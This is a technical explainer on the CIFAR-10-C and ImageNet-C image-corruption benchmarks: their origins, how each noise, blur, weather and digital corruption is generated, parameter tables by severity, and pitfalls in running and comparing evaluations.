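# CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C: testing image classifiers on low-, mid- and high-frequency corruptions

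## What the corruption benchmarks are and what they were built to measure

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets for image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Each is a copy of an older, widely used test set in which an algorithm has added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts to every image. A corruption is a change of this kind, made by a fixed procedure that takes no account of the model under test. The standard suite has 15 corruptions, each at five severities from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). Researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images with its accuracy on the originals (its clean accuracy) to measure how much it depends on image quality.

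### The undamaged originals

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and ships. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to the ImageNet project. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted versions of the validation images.

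High clean accuracy on either set shows only that a classifier copes with new pictures of the kind it trained on, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose CIFAR-10's test images at random from each class. For ImageNet, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe querying several image search engines for each class and paying people online to confirm that the object was there. They told these checkers to keep cluttered scenes and half-hidden objects, so the set includes more than studio shots. They gathered the validation and test images in the same way as the training images, then split them at random.

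Images that follow a different distribution from the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, give the example of a medical model that learns from one hospital's images and then does badly on those from another hospital's equipment. Corrupting images creates this kind of shift artificially. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, so a drop in accuracy can only come from the corruption. New photographs would also differ in subject, pose and background, and nobody could tell which difference caused the drop.

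### Tests on damaged images before 2019

Researchers knew early on that classifiers do worse on poor-quality images. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four well-known networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images degraded with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100, but blur and noise reduced it greatly. At the second-highest of ten noise levels, the networks averaged under 20% accuracy, though Dodge and Karam thought anyone could still easily recognise the images.

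Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, showed photographs of ten dog breeds to 15 people hired online and to three networks. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs, but people did much better on blurred and noisy ones, even after the networks had trained on the same type of distortion. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested five observers under stricter laboratory conditions. The observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of 16 categories. Light noise cut the accuracy of the network VGG-16 from 89.91% to 44.02%, while the observers' accuracy fell from 80.50% to 75.13%. Under heavy noise, two of the other networks classified nearly every image as a bottle.

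These networks are all old now, and the gap between them and human observers applies to that generation. Another finding from the period is more relevant to test design. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on twelve kinds of image degradation in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Networks trained on one kind beat people at that kind but did extremely poorly on others. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) did not carry over to uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

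These results were also hard to compare. Dodge and Karam tested noise up to a standard deviation of 100 in 2016, then raised the limit to 200 in 2017 because they had found that people still performed well at 100. The change made sense for their purpose, but it left researchers without an agreed test for new, more robust networks.

### What Hendrycks and Dietterich built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out to provide that test. They hoped a general dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Goal posts move when papers use different kinds or strengths of corruption, so a higher score may reflect an easier test rather than a better model. Cherry picking means reporting only the corruptions on which a method does well.

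ImageNet-C is a fixed, published set of 3.75 million corrupted images. It contains ImageNet's 50,000 validation images altered by 15 corruption algorithms in four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five severities. Where possible, the corruptions also vary within a severity, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, a 2018 draft by Hendrycks and Dietterich, shows why the range of corruptions matters. They ran the test images through a standard denoising program before classifying them. This helped on noisy images, but across the whole suite it raised the mean corruption error (mCE, a score relative to a baseline model, where lower is better) from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attribute the increase to the denoiser slightly smoothing images that had no noise. Tests on noise alone would have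 made the denoiser look like an improvement.

The suite can measure tolerance of unfamiliar damage only if the classifier hasn't been trained on that damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does it to say so clearly. They allow data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. They also allow training on distortions from outside the suite, such as uniform noise. For tuning a method, they supply four further corruptions, one per category, so that nobody needs to tune on the test corruptions.

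In the first results, the error rate on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet (2012) to 23.9% for ResNet-50 (2015). Errors on corrupted images fell too, but the rise in error from clean to corrupted images was about the same for both networks and, if anything, slightly larger for ResNet-50.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

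Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image from the clean distribution *D*, *y* its correct label, and *c* a corruption from the set *C*. The formula gives the share of images that the classifier still gets right under each corruption, averaged over all the corruptions.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy was 86.90% at severity 1, 81.34% at severity 2, 74.92% at severity 3, 67.64% at severity 4 and 56.49% at severity 5. The mean of these, 73.5%, is its corruption robustness.

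The definition weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but that average gives all 15 equal weight, so snow counts as much as JPEG compression regardless of which corruptions a given camera encounters. The average also assumes that the correct label still applies after the image is corrupted, which is doubtful at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C on the grounds that the damage often hides the object.

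Most robustness research at the time dealt with something else, the adversarial example, which is an image that someone has altered very slightly and on purpose so that a particular classifier gets it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where δ is the alteration and *b* a small budget that limits its size. The average has become a minimum. Read literally, the formula applies a single δ to every image, whereas attackers normally compute a new one for each. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a version that avoids the ambiguity: the share of clean images that have no misclassified point within a distance ε.

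Ford and colleagues also worked out how the two quantities relate. Suppose a classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and suppose it errs on a fraction μ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The nearest error then lies at distance

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *d* is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, from the original. The classifier therefore gets 99 noisy copies in 100 right, and yet a well-aimed change less than a twentieth as large defeats it.

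Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to this prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, since a classifier that makes some errors in noise must also have errors close to the original image. Results from two training methods supported this. Adversarial training, which uses images altered within a small limit to mislead the model, improved tolerance of both noise and attacks, as did augmentation with Gaussian noise. Each method helped most with the problem it targeted. The geometric argument covers only Gaussian noise and gives no formula for corruptions such as fog, which is one reason to test on the whole suite.

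### The editions

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the same corruptions to several image sets. Their notes, which ecosyste.ms reproduces under *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, list ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes, Tiny ImageNet-C with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C for quicker experiments. The two CIFAR versions keep the 32-by-32-pixel format and have ten and 100 classes. The related -P datasets (ImageNet-P, CIFAR-10-P) contain short sequences in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame, and are used to measure how often a classifier's prediction changes.

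The small-image editions are convenient but not reliable substitutes for the large-image one. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger images.

### Spatial frequency

Researchers often group the corruptions by the spatial frequencies they affect. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The smooth shading of a sky is low frequency, while fur, gravel and sharp outlines need high frequencies.

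The Fourier transform gives frequency an exact meaning by rewriting an image as a sum of wavy stripe patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. The list of strengths is the image's spectrum. The finest pattern an image can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, which is 16 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 112 across the 224-pixel crop usually used for ImageNet classifiers. Sixteen cycles is therefore the top of the range in CIFAR-10-C but fairly coarse detail in ImageNet-C, so "high frequency" can mean different things when a paper uses it for both.

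Corruptions affect different parts of the frequency spectrum. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and weakens fine ones. Noise adds fine grain. Fog adds wide, soft patches of brightness, a change mostly at low frequencies. Hendrycks and Dietterich sort corruptions into four categories by cause, and these don't match the frequency groups. Grouping by frequency also helps explain why the denoiser failed, since a program that removes fine grain also removes some real fine detail.

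### Who uses the suites now

The benchmarks are still in regular use, but less and less for their original purpose of ranking classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Developers of large general-purpose vision models report ImageNet-C among their standard results. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on a Meta model that learns from images without labels, reports that the frozen network with a simple classifier on top was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared.

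Others use the corrupted images to study test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on the unlabelled test images as they arrive. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, TENT, which adjusts a few parameters to make the network's predictions more confident, raised accuracy at severity 5 from 56.49% to 81.42%. Because the suite separates its 75 conditions, they could also see that each of the three methods they tried did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven conditions, mainly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast that the model already handled well.

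Researchers also use CIFAR-10-C as a controlled source of distribution shift in work that is not mainly about robustness. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses five of its corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5 to test which parts of a network carry useful information. The scoring method, mCE, has also been applied beyond the original benchmark images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes it for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, over its own set of 49 corruptions. On one set of questions, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, had an mCE of 62.9%, relative to 100% for a reference model. On a harder set, a different model was best, with 85.0%.

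## How each corruption is made

A small set of image-processing functions makes the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich published them in the online repository hendrycks/robustness, so anyone can check what happens to each pixel. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy with the settings for both suites. It applies CIFAR-10-C's settings to images up to 32 pixels wide and ImageNet-C's to images wider than 64. Almost all of its ImageNet-C settings match those that *OODFace* (2024), a face recognition benchmark, took from a separate library. They also match the five settings that *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) took directly from the repository.

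Most of the functions begin by dividing the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255, so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1. A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. At the end they clip the result, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and multiply by 255.

### Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse

Gaussian noise imitates the grain in photographs taken in low light. A warm sensor also adds grain, as *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, points out. The code adds a separate random number to each colour value of each pixel. These numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation rises with severity from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C. At 0.38, a mid-grey value has about a one-in-five chance of falling outside the valid range and being clipped to 0 or 1.

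Light arrives in separate photons, so a sensor's count varies even when the scene doesn't change. Shot noise imitates this variation. The code multiplies each value *x* by a constant *c*, draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts) with mean *cx*, and divides that number by *c*. The constant is the average photon count at full brightness, so it falls as severity rises. The noise has standard deviation √(*x*/*c*), so it is strongest in bright areas and leaves pure black unchanged. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, *c* is 3, which leaves each colour value only four possible levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) instead of the original 256.

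Impulse noise imitates data errors, such as bits flipped in transmission or mistakes made when the camera digitises its signal. The code picks a share of the colour values at random and sets each one to 0 or 1. It treats red, green and blue separately, so it produces coloured specks as well as black and white ones. The highest share in ImageNet-C is 27%, which affects about 61% of pixels.

### Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom

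A blur replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) notes that blurs can look alike but have different causes. Defocus blur depends on the lens and its focus, and motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open.

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, so the defocus function averages each pixel over a disc of neighbours. In ImageNet-C the disc covers 29 pixels at severity 1 (radius 3) and 317 at severity 5 (radius 10). In CIFAR-10-C the radius is 0.5 or less at the first three severities, so the disc contains only the pixel itself. All the blur at those severities comes from a light smoothing that the function applies to soften the disc's edge, and at severity 1 the original pixel has about 84% of the weight. At severity 5 each pixel becomes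 the plain average of a 3-by-3 block.

Frosted glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. The code blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a random near neighbour, and blurs again. Three settings control it: the width of the blur, the maximum swap distance and the number of swapping passes. Not all of them increase with severity. ImageNet-C makes three passes at severity 3 and only two at severity 5, but the maximum swap distance rises from two pixels to four. In CIFAR-10-C at severity 1, the blur is only 0.05 pixels wide, too narrow to have any effect, so the swaps cause all the damage.

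Motion blur imitates the effect of a camera moving quickly. The code averages pixels along a line, with the greatest weight in the middle, so that each point becomes a streak. The line's angle is chosen at random from a 90-degree range, and its length and the spread of the weights increase with severity. YAMLE uses a rewritten version of this function to avoid the Wand library, so its streaks may not exactly match those in the published images.

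Zoom blur imitates a camera that moves rapidly towards an object. The code enlarges the image by a series of slightly different factors, crops each copy to the original size, and averages the copies with the original. The middle of the picture barely moves, so it stays fairly sharp, while the edges smear outwards. In ImageNet-C, the largest factor is about 1.1 at severity 1 and 1.3 at severity 5.

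### Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness

The weather functions paint effects onto a flat picture without any information about distance, which limits how closely they resemble real weather.

Snow takes the most steps. The code fills a layer with random values, enlarges it so that single values become flakes, and removes values below a cut-off. It blurs the remaining flakes along a slanting line at a random angle. It then mixes the photograph with a paler copy in which no value is below half the maximum. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C the paler copy has a weight of 45%, so a black pixel rises to about 57 out of 255 even where no flake lands. Finally the code adds the flakes twice, the second time after turning the layer by 180 degrees.

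Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The code picks one of a few stored pictures of ice, cuts out a piece at random, and computes

$$x' = \rho\,x + \omega\,x_{\text{ice}}$$

For frost in ImageNet-C, the weight ρ on the photograph falls from 1 to 0.6 over the five severities, and the weight ω on the ice picture rises from 0.4 to 0.75. The two weights always sum to more than 1, so frost also tends to brighten the picture. YAMLE's code lists six ice pictures but picks at random from only the first five.

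For fog, the code first draws a cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics for making random landscapes. The algorithm starts from a very coarse grid, fills in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats on a grid twice as fine with a smaller random amount. The result is a cloud *F* with values between 0 and 1. The code combines it with the image as

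$$x' = (x + c_1 F)\,\frac{m}{m + c_1}$$

where *m* is the largest value in the image and *c*₁ is the thickness of the fog. The fraction shrinks the differences between pixels. If *m* is 1, the photograph keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 of ImageNet-C and 25% at severity 5. A second setting, the decay, controls how fast the random amounts shrink from one grid to the next. It falls as severity rises, which gives the cloud more small-scale detail.

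The brightness corruption simulates changes in daylight. The code converts the image to a format that stores hue, saturation and brightness separately, adds a constant to the brightness, and converts the image back. The constant is always positive, so the benchmark has overexposed images but no underexposed ones. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C the constant is 0.5, and any pixel whose strongest colour value was above 0.5 reaches maximum brightness.

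### Digital: contrast, elastic, pixelate and JPEG

Contrast varies with the lighting and with the colour of the object. The code takes the average of each colour channel over the whole image and moves every value towards it:

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x-\mu)$$

The factor *c* is the share of the contrast that remains. In ImageNet-C, it falls from 0.4 to 0.05. At 0.05, the full range of 256 levels shrinks to about 13, so storing the result as whole numbers removes much of the fine shading.

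The elastic transform stretches and squeezes parts of the image. The code first shifts three reference points by random amounts and skews the whole image to fit. It then gives every pixel its own small displacement, smoothed so that neighbours move together. In a 224-pixel ImageNet-C image, the reference points can move by up to 22 pixels at severity 1 and 45 at severity 2, so skew is the main effect. From severity 3 on, the limit is about 4 pixels and most of the distortion comes from fine ripples. Severities 1 and 2 therefore apply a different kind of distortion from severities 3 to 5, rather than a weaker version of the same one.

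Pixelation occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The code shrinks the image by averaging the pixels that fall into each new cell, then enlarges it without smoothing, which produces visible squares. ImageNet-C shrinks the width to 60% at severity 1 and to 25% at severity 5, where the squares are 4 by 4 pixels.

For JPEG compression, the code saves the image in the JPEG format at a low quality setting and opens it again. Quality falls from 25 to 7 in ImageNet-C. Dodge and Karam had found that accuracy held up well until quality dropped below 10, and only severity 5 goes past that point. (The published ImageNet-C images of every type also carry a little JPEG damage, because the benchmark stores them as lightly compressed JPEGs.)

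### The four validation corruptions

The four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate, one from each group.

For speckle noise, the code multiplies each pixel value by a random number and adds the product to the original, so bright pixels receive more noise than dark ones. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving nearer pixels more weight, and the blur widens as severity increases.

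Spatter, the extra weather corruption, imitates rain or mud on a lens. The code makes a random layer, smooths it and keeps only the highest values as drops. At severities 1 to 3, it draws pale turquoise water with shaded edges. At severities 4 and 5, it draws brown mud, which covers the picture completely where it is thickest.

Saturate changes how vivid the colours are, but its severity levels don't run from mild to strong. The code multiplies the saturation by 0.3 at severity 1 and by 0.1 at severity 2, which leaves the image nearly grey. At severity 3 it doubles the saturation. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C it multiplies the saturation by 20 and adds 0.2, so any pixel with more than a trace of colour becomes fully saturated. Researchers who tune on saturate therefore won't see accuracy decline smoothly from severity 1 to 5.

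### The settings in both suites

These are YAMLE's settings at severities 1, 3 and 5. If a corruption has several settings, they follow the order in the first column. Blur settings are in pixels, and elastic settings are multiples of the image's width.

| Corruption and settings | ImageNet-C, 1 | ImageNet-C, 3 | ImageNet-C, 5 | CIFAR-10-C, 1 | CIFAR-10-C, 3 | CIFAR-10-C, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
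| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise: photons at full brightness | 60 | 12 | 3 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Impulse noise: share of values replaced | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Defocus: disc radius; edge smoothing | 3; 0.1 | 6; 0.5 | 10; 0.5 | 0.3; 0.4 | 0.5; 0.6 | 1.5; 0.1 |
| Frosted glass: blur width; distance; passes | 0.7; 1; 2 | 1; 2; 3 | 1.5; 4; 2 | 0.05; 1; 1 | 0.4; 1; 1 | 0.4; 1; 2 |
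| Motion: half-length of line; spread | 10; 3 | 15; 8 | 20; 15 | 6; 1 | 6; 2 | 9; 2.5 |
| Zoom: largest enlargement (approximate) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Snow, flakes: mean; spread; enlargement; cut-off | 0.1; 0.3; 3; 0.5 | 0.55; 0.3; 4; 0.9 | 0.55; 0.3; 2.5; 0.85 | 0.1; 0.2; 1; 0.6 | 0.15; 0.3; 1.75; 0.55 | 0.3; 0.3; 1.25; 0.65 |
| Snow, rest: half-length of streak; spread; weight of photograph | 10; 4; 0.8 | 12; 8; 0.7 | 12; 12; 0.55 | 8; 3; 0.95 | 10; 4; 0.9 | 14; 12; 0.8 |
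| Frost: weight of photograph; weight of ice | 1; 0.4 | 0.7; 0.7 | 0.6; 0.75 | 1; 0.2 | 0.9; 0.4 | 0.75; 0.45 |
| Fog: thickness; decay | 1.5; 2 | 2.5; 1.7 | 3; 1.4 | 0.2; 3 | 0.75; 2.5 | 1.5; 1.75 |
| Brightness: amount added | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Contrast: share kept | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Elastic: ripple strength; ripple smoothing; largest shift of reference points | 2; 0.7; 0.1 | 0.05; 0.01; 0.02 | 0.12; 0.01; 0.02 | 0; 0; 0.08 | 0.08; 0.06; 0.06 | 0.1; 0.03; 0.03 |
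| Pixelate: share of width kept | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| JPEG: quality | 25 | 15 | 7 | 80 | 58 | 40 |
| Speckle noise: standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur: width | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Spatter: mean; spread; smoothing; cut-off | 0.65; 0.3; 4; 0.69 | 0.65; 0.3; 2; 0.68 | 0.67; 0.4; 1; 0.65 | 0.62; 0.1; 0.7; 0.7 | 0.65; 0.3; 1; 0.69 | 0.65; 0.1; 0.5; 0.68 |
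| Spatter: liquid, with its strength (water) or edge smoothing (mud) | water, 0.6 | water, 0.5 | mud, 1.5 | water, 0.5 | water, 0.5 | mud, 0.6 |
| Saturate: multiplier; amount added | 0.3; 0 | 2; 0 | 20; 0.2 | 0.3; 0 | 1.5; 0 | 2.5; 0.2 |

Some of the difference between the suites comes from image size. At severity 5, the defocus radius is 10 pixels in ImageNet-C and 1.5 pixels in CIFAR-10-C, but the two are about equal relative to image width (4.5% of 224 pixels and 4.7% of 32 pixels).

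CIFAR-10-C also uses milder settings for noise, contrast and JPEG quality, which don't depend on image width. Its heaviest shot noise (50 photons) is close to ImageNet-C's lightest (60). Its lowest JPEG quality, 40, is higher than ImageNet-C's highest, 25. Its thickest fog reduces contrast exactly as much as ImageNet-C's thinnest. This is probably because a 32×32 image has 49 times fewer pixels than a 224×224 one, so the same noise hides much more of the object. Because the same severity number means something different in each suite, a classifier's accuracy at severity 3 in one is a poor guide to its accuracy at severity 3 in the other.

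### Four pixels worked by hand

Suppose one colour channel of an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between light (200) and dark (40). Each row begins 200, 40, 200, 40, and the channel's average is 120.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random draw to each pixel value. Suppose the draw for a pixel value of 200 is +1 standard deviation. At severity 1 of ImageNet-C, the standard deviation is 0.08 × 255 = 20.4, so the value becomes 220. At severity 5, the standard deviation is 96.9, so the value would reach 297 and is clipped to 255.

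The first pixel is 80 above the average of 120. Contrast at severity 1 keeps 40% of that difference, which gives 120 + 32 = 152. Severity 5 keeps 5%, which gives 124.

Pixelation at severity 1 reduces each row of 224 pixels to 134 cells, so some cells average two neighbouring pixels and others hold only one. In a striped image whose rows alternate between light pixels at 200 and dark pixels at 40, starting with a light one, the first two pixels share a cell and both become 120. The third has its own cell and stays at 200. The fourth and fifth share a cell and also become 120. At severity 5 every cell covers four columns, and the stripes disappear.

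| Result for 200, 40, 200, 40 (fractions dropped) | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 220, 29, 179, 70 | 255, 0, 103, 185 | 210, 34, 189, 55 | 225, 27, 174, 78 |
| Contrast | 152, 88, 152, 88 | 124, 116, 124, 116 | 180, 60, 180, 60 | 132, 108, 132, 108 |
| Pixelate | 120, 120, 200, 120 | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 200, 40, 200, 40 | 120, 120, 200, 120 |

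Under heavy noise the third pixel, from a light stripe, ends up darker than the fourth, from a dark one, but the stripes would still show if each column were averaged. Low contrast keeps the pattern intact but leaves a difference of only 8 between light and dark. Pixelation at severity 5 of ImageNet-C permanently destroys this pattern, but it would barely change a wide, smooth patch of sky. Pixelation at severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C leaves the four pixels and about three-quarters of any image unchanged, because it reduces each side from 32 pixels to 30 cells, so only two pairs of columns and two pairs of rows merge.

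### How even the severity steps are

Becker and colleagues measured how much ImageNet-C's corruptions change an image by applying all 19 to photographs from COCO, a standard object detection dataset, and computing the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the clean and corrupted versions. PSNR expresses the average squared difference between pixel values on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a drop of 10 decibels means the average squared difference is ten times larger.

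Gaussian noise falls steadily from 22.3 decibels at severity 1 to 10.6 at severity 5, in steps of two or three decibels. Other corruptions start and end at quite different values. At severity 3, JPEG compression is at 26.7 decibels, defocus 22.2, fog 12.3 and frost 9.7. Frost at severity 1 (12.4) changes pixel values far more than JPEG compression at severity 5 (24.4).

Some corruptions leave the image closer to the original at a higher severity. Elastic scores 12.8 at severity 2 and 18.7 at severity 3, which fits the change in its settings from skewing the picture to rippling it. Frost is slightly closer to the original at severity 4 than at severity 3, probably because its two weights add up to 1.35 instead of 1.4 and push fewer pixels to white. Saturate is closer at severity 3 than at severity 2.

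PSNR is a poor guide to how hard an image is to recognise. Brightness at severity 5 scores only 9.4 dB, although the objects usually remain easy to see, and a small sideways shift lowers PSNR by many decibels without hiding anything. Becker and colleagues present their figures as descriptions of strength, not predictions of difficulty. Even so, the figures are a reason not to treat severity 3 as the same level of damage across the suite.

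*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) combined four corruptions from the published files with six new ones, such as lost scan lines and covered patches. It set the strength of the new ones so that severity 1 was near 25 decibels and severity 5 near 12 to 14. That range is close to Becker and colleagues' measurements for noise, but several weather corruptions are already near the bottom of it at severity 1, and JPEG never falls far below 25 decibels. Other papers extend the scale past severity 5, where results are no longer benchmark results. *ConwayNet* (2026), for example, continues the noise corruptions up to severity 9, which is close to pure noise.

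### Random and fixed corruptions

Nine of the 15 corruptions involve chance:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise draw new random values for every image.
- Frosted glass blur exchanges pixels at random, and motion blur picks a random angle.
- Snow has random flakes and a random angle, frost a random piece of ice, and fog a new cloud for each image.
- Elastic draws new shifts and ripples.

The other six (defocus, zoom, brightness, contrast, pixelate and JPEG) are fixed, so the same image at the same severity always gives the same result. Among the validation corruptions, speckle noise and spatter are random, while Gaussian blur and saturate are fixed.

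The random functions produce different images each time they run, which can shift the score slightly. According to the benchmark's notes, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, the stored files are therefore strongly preferred to corruptions computed during the test. The dataset collection of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, instead regenerates the images with fixed random numbers, so all its users get the same ones. Copies of the code can also differ in the image sizes they accept. YAMLE's fog function accepts only widths that are powers of two, and its frost function stops with an error above 64 pixels, so neither can process a standard 224-pixel ImageNet image.

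## Running the test: files, settings and what must be reported

A tester has to decide where the corrupted images come from, which corruptions and severities to include, how to resize and load the images, and whether the model may change during the test. Published papers differ on all of these. Wang and colleagues released common test code partly because evaluation practices were inconsistent.

The easiest way to catch mistakes is to start with a network whose scores are known. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists an error of 82.0% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and 43.5% for WideResNet-28, a common network for small images, on CIFAR-10-C. If the same network with the same weights gives an error several points away from these figures, something in the set-up differs.

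### Published files or corruptions applied in memory

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Researchers can also apply the corruptions in memory, which means running the corruption code on clean images and passing the result straight to the model. The two versions look almost identical to people, but a classifier can score very differently on them.

Ford and colleagues tested both versions with Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. They trained one copy of it on ordinary images and another on images with added Gaussian noise. These are the two networks' accuracies (%) on contrast and fog in ImageNet-C:

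| Corruption and severity | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, files | Noise-trained, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Contrast 2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Contrast 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Contrast 4 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Contrast 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Fog 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog 2 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
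| Fog 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Fog 4 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Fog 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

At contrast severity 4, the ordinary network classifies 30.7% of images correctly when the corruption is applied in memory and 16.2% when the images are read from the JPEG files. The contrast corruption has no randomness, so a different random draw can't be the cause. The drop is probably so large because JPEG compression discards faint detail, and at that severity little else is left of the object.

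The storage format also changes which network looks better. In memory, the ordinary network does better at every severity of both fog and contrast. On the files, the noise-trained network does better at severities 1 to 3. Averaged over all five severities, noise training worsens the result in memory by about 6 points on each corruption (45.2% against 39.0% on contrast, 59.9% against 54.0% on fog). On the files it worsens the result by about 0.1 points, so someone who had only the files would conclude that noise training does no harm on these corruptions.

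Noise training also improves accuracy on Gaussian noise much less when the test uses the files than when the noise is applied in memory. In memory, the noise-trained network scores 67.5% and the ordinary one 40.3%. On the files, the noise-trained network scores 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%. At severity 5, the noise-trained network's score falls from 57% in memory to 10% on the files. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the files to compression artefacts that people can hardly see.

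Their overall averages, 45.0% and 52.6% in memory against 38.8% and 42.7% on the files, aren't directly comparable, because the in-memory averages leave out motion blur, snow and frost, which they couldn't run in memory. Comparing the results for each corruption separately avoids this problem.

Saving the in-memory images as JPEGs of the same quality as the files, reloading them and repeating the test shows how much of a gap comes from compression. If the new score matches the score on the files, compression explains the gap. Otherwise, the likely causes are a different image size or code version.

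The published ImageNet-C files are the better default because most published scores use them. In-memory results are a useful addition, for example to measure how a model performs on noise alone. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this compression problem, since its files store images as plain arrays of pixel values.

### Which corruptions

The CIFAR-10-C download has the 15 test corruptions and the four intended for tuning in one folder, so a program that loops over every image file averages over 19 corruptions. ImageNet-C has the four extra corruptions in a separate archive, so the same program usually averages over 15.

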